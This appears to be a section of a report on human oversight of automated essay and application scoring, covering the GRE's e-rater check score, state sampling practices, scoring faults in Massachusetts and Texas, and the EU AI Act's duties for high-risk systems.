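The prediction that models will diverge from experts is mostly untested, because testing it requires a trusted expert judgment of each applicant. The models' preference for confident answers is consistent with the prediction, but the study that found this preference would need recruiters' scores for the same answers to show that the models differ from experts.

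The subgroup prediction is about differences in how people write, so name-swap audits don't test it. The salary study provides better evidence, because typically male wording raised the estimates regardless of the name. If women use less of this wording to describe themselves, a model that favors it will underrate them even when it can't tell that they are women. But the researchers supplied the wording themselves, so a proper test would need real résumés from equally qualified men and women, with the names removed.

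## Human checks and legal duties on machine scoring

An applicant whom a machine wrongly rejects is unlikely to find out. Testing organisations face a similar problem, which they address by having people also score some or all of the work that machines score. How well this protects candidates depends mostly on how much of the work people read.

### How the GRE used e-rater as a check

ETS decided not to count e-rater's scores towards a candidate's GRE result because e-rater scored essays from mainland China too high. Wendler and Bridgeman describe the system ETS used instead, called a check score. A person and e-rater each scored the essay from 1 to 6. If the two scores were within half a point of each other, the person's score stood. Otherwise a second person read the essay, and the candidate got the average of the two human scores. If the human scores differed by more than a point, a third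 person read the essay.

These invented essays show how the rule works:

| Essay | First reader | E-rater | Further readers | Result with the check | Average of first reader and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 4.2 | None | 4 | 4.1 |
| Full of stock passages | 3 | 4.4 | 3 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Overrated by a tired reader | 5 | 3.3 | 3, then 3 | 3 | 4.15 |

(The last result assumes that ETS dropped the score furthest from the others, as it did when two people scored every essay.)

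The check catches errors by both the human reader and the machine, but it still requires a lot of human reading. ETS expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need more than one reader, so it would save a little over half of the second readings.

E-rater could still influence results slightly, because it determined which essays got a second reading. Suppose an essay deserves 3.5, so half of all readers give it a 3 and half give it a 4. If e-rater gives it 3.5, either score stands, and the average result is 3.5. If e-rater gives it 4.1, a first reader's 4 stands, but a 3 triggers a second reading, and the result is 3 or 3.5. The average result rises to about 3.63. E-rater's 0.6-point error therefore adds about 0.13 points. It would have added 0.3 if ETS had averaged e-rater's score with the reader's. Ramineni and Williamson concluded that the check had prevented harm to candidates'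 scores, so any such effect was probably small.

### A deliberately biased machine

To test how the check would work with a worse machine, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, biased e-rater to imitate the effect of training it on essays by weaker candidates. This increased the need for extra readings by "between 5% and 8%".

That increase could be a percentage of the original number or percentage points. If 44% of essays needed a second reader before, a relative increase would raise the share to about 46–48%, while a percentage-point increase would raise it to 49–52%.

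The final scores agreed with all-human scoring more closely than before, because a less accurate machine disagrees with readers more often and so sends more essays to a second person. A machine that disagreed with every reader would send every essay to two people, which is how the GRE worked before e-rater. The check therefore turns a machine's errors into extra work for readers. But the experiment imitated a fault in e-rater's training as a whole, so it is weaker evidence about errors that affect only one group of writers.

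### From checking to averaging

ETS later partly gave up this protection. One reason may be an earlier experiment, included in Wendler and Bridgeman, on 5,950 people who had taken the GRE writing test twice. It compared four ways of scoring one test by how well each predicted the same person's score on the other test, which was based on at least four human readings.

| Scoring of each essay | Within half a point of the other sitting | Within one point |
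|---|---|---|
| One reader | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One reader, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two readers | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| Average of one reader and e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

Averaging did best, though by a small margin, and it needs only one reader per essay. But these figures combine all candidates, so they could hide a large error for one group.

Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued for counting e-rater's score in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*. By about the same time, ETS was telling universities in its *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* that the GRE averaged the human and e-rater scores if they closely agreed.

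This matters for candidates whom e-rater overrates, because rounding can double their gain. If a reader gives both essays a 3, e-rater gives both a 3.5, and a half-point difference still counts as close, the average of 3.25 rounds up to a writing score of 3.5, whereas the check would have given 3.0.

Since September 2023, the GRE has had only one essay. In its 2025–26 guide for universities, ETS says that the essay receives an e-rater score but does not explain how that score is combined with a human reader's. Before it introduced e-rater, ETS had found that one essay with one reader did not produce reliable scores.

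### States that read only a sample

All these versions of the GRE's safeguard need a human score for every essay. Without one, e-rater's score has nothing to disagree with.

In Motherboard's 2019 survey, at least 21 American states used machines to score essays in their school tests. Three of them also had a person score every essay. The other 18 had people read only a random sample, usually between 5% and 20%.

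Checking a sample of essays can reveal a fault that affects many essays, and the state can then rescore them all. But checking a sample doesn't help a pupil whose essay is outside it and gets a wrong score for some unusual reason.

Massachusetts uses both systems. According to *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025), from the state's education department (DESE), a machine and a person both score every grade 10 essay. In grades 3 to 8, the machine scores first and people read 10% of the essays.

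In summer 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit the pupils' essays. A district official rescored three of them. Two were off by one and two points, and the third had received 0 out of 7 when she thought it deserved 6. The testing contractor investigated and found a temporary technical fault. It had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). (The state also put the damage at one or two students per affected district, but 1,400 essays in 145 districts is nearly ten each.)

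The state learned of the fault from districts, which it lets see preliminary results and report problems, not from its 10% sample. If the sample was random, people probably read about 140 of the faulty essays among the roughly 75,000 they checked. Even if the machine had scored all 140 six points too low, the average score in the sample would have fallen by only 0.01 points. Someone would have had to look into individual disagreements between the machine and human readers to notice the fault. With a check like the GRE's, a 0 from the machine and a 6 from a reader would have immediately brought in a second reader.

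The scorer was trained on essays that people had marked, as are older essay scorers and fine-tuned language models. The case is therefore evidence about the checks rather than about either kind of machine.

### Rescoring in Texas

Texas has people score a larger share, at least 25% of the written answers in its school tests, known as STAAR. An automated engine scores the answers first, and the Texas Education Agency uses the human scores to monitor the engine. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state first used this system on a limited basis in December 2023. The Austin Chronicle calls the scorer a machine-learning engine, a term that covers both older scorers and language models.

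School superintendents soon complained that far more written answers were getting zeros. The agency blamed a new scoring rubric rather than the engine, according to NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system, giving thousands of students zeros*. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from a regional body that supports schools, defended the zeros, saying pupils had written off topic or had not answered the question. The number of zeros can't show whether the engine was at fault, because the test and the scoring method changed at around the same time. A better test would be to have people score a random sample of the zero-scored answers without knowing the engine's score.

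Districts that doubt a score can ask for a person to rescore the test. In one school year, they requested this for about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reported that nearly 6,200 scores, or 28%, had changed so far, with the agency still working through the requests. Dallas alone submitted thousands of tests, and about a third of those scores rose.

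The 28% figure is not the engine's error rate, because districts choose which tests to send, presumably those with the most doubtful scores, and the agency never lowers a score. Under that rule, some scores would rise even if a person had scored the test the first time. In two sets of essays from the 2012 competition, two human readers gave different marks to 24% and 36% of essays. If the second reader gave the higher mark in half of those cases, rescoring would raise 12% to 18% of marks simply because readers vary.

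Appeals can succeed often even when people do all the marking. Karjus and colleagues report that in Estonia, where two people mark each essay in the grade 12 national exam, 51% of 69 appeals raised the score in 2023 and 60% of 96 did in 2024.

Scores changed on 0.2% of all reading tests, but that isn't the error rate, because nobody rescored most of the others. Districts have to pay $50 per student up front for rescoring, according to *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, by ATPE, a teachers' association. The state expected machine scoring to save more than $15 million a year.

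Arlington submitted 4,370 requests, which would cost about $218,500 at that price. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that the state's 2025 school ratings did not initially include the results. According to CBS News Texas' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*, six schools moved up a letter grade and 38 others gained points after the district appealed. A district with less money might not have found out that its scores were too low.

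For the December 2025 tests, the Texas Education Agency introduced automatic rescoring of essays by students within one point of the next performance level. This focuses rescoring on students whose level a small error could change, but it would miss many large errors. A student who wrongly loses six points, like the one in Lowell, may end up too far below the next level to qualify.

A larger correction came in 2026, when about 27,200 Texas students gained credit after experts reviewed more than 1.6 million exams, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The changes affected questions that ask for a number, word or short phrase, and the engine had scored none of those answers. An agency spokesperson gave the example of allowing "ferst" when the correct answer was "first". The review changed more than four times as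 many scores as the districts' requests had, partly because it did not depend on anyone complaining.

### Checks on coursework and job applications

A lecturer who asks a chatbot for a mark has no second score unless a person marks the work too. A university could copy the GRE's check, but it would need a lot of second marking. In the study of three British universities, the averaged marks of three language models typically differed from staff marks by 6.7 to 10.5 marks. If those errors follow a bell curve, 46% to 63% of assignments would need a second marker under a rule that calls one in whenever the gap exceeds five marks. That would save work where two people already mark everything, and add work where only one person does.

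A looser limit sends fewer essays to a third marker but lets more errors through. Under Estonia's 30% limit, only 5.5% of essays needed a third marker in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024.

AI-written essays are also a problem in coursework, though supervised exams can mostly avoid them. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, reports that e-rater gave such essays higher scores than human readers did. Hao, a research director at ETS, recommends that scoring systems check for AI-written work before scoring where the rules forbid it, and that developers keep updating the detectors. A human check would also help, since human readers gave these essays lower scores.

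In hiring, a GRE-style check would require someone to read every application, which removes most of the reason for using software. It would be less work for recruiters to read a random sample of the rejected applications without knowing what the software decided. This would show whether the software often rejects good candidates, but, like the states' samples, it would help few of those candidates. Job applicants also lack the protection that worked in Massachusetts, where a teacher could compare the essays with their scores.

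### Correcting the machine or deferring to it

A check also fails if the reader sees the machine's score first and defers to it. A reader who sees e-rater's 4.4 for the stock essay might give it a 4 instead of a 3. The gap is then only 0.4, so no second reader sees the essay and the 4 stands. ETS ran e-rater in the background, which should have kept the first reader's score independent.

The Texas results are some evidence that people will correct a machine, since rescoring changed the scores on 28% of the tests districts sent in. But a request for rescoring already suggests the score is too low, and some of those answers may have had human scores to begin with. The figures also can't show how many errors the rescorers left uncorrected. To measure deference directly, researchers could give markers the same essays with and without a machine's mark, and make some of those marks wrong on purpose.

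### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate what students have learned, decide who gets into a school or university, filter job applications, or evaluate job candidates. The legal duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force that July and postponed them to 2 December 2027.

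The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of the data behind it and document how it works. The system must also be accurate enough for its purpose and resist attempts to manipulate its output, which seems to include instructions hidden in an essay or a résumé. An employer or school that uses the system must tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it. This could be the most useful part of the law for job applicants, who otherwise may not know that software rejected them.

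The Act also requires human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits and override it, and the developer must design it so that they can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

A check like the GRE's original one might be exempt from most of these duties. The Act exempts some systems that only look for departures from a person's usual decisions, and its introduction gives the example of software that flags inconsistencies in a teacher's grading after the teacher has finished. Averaging the machine's score into the result would fit this exemption less easily, because the machine's score then changes the grade.

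Karjus and colleagues interpret the Act to mean that no EU country may fully automate the grading of important exams, and that trained assessors must remain responsible for final scores. They also cite a 2023 report in which the US Office of Educational Technology recommended that teachers keep the authority to decide.

But the Act does not set the share of essays that a person must read. When a system identifies people by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no such rule for grades or job applications. An exam board that had people read one essay in ten could therefore argue that it had human oversight, even though no person had checked the other nine scores.
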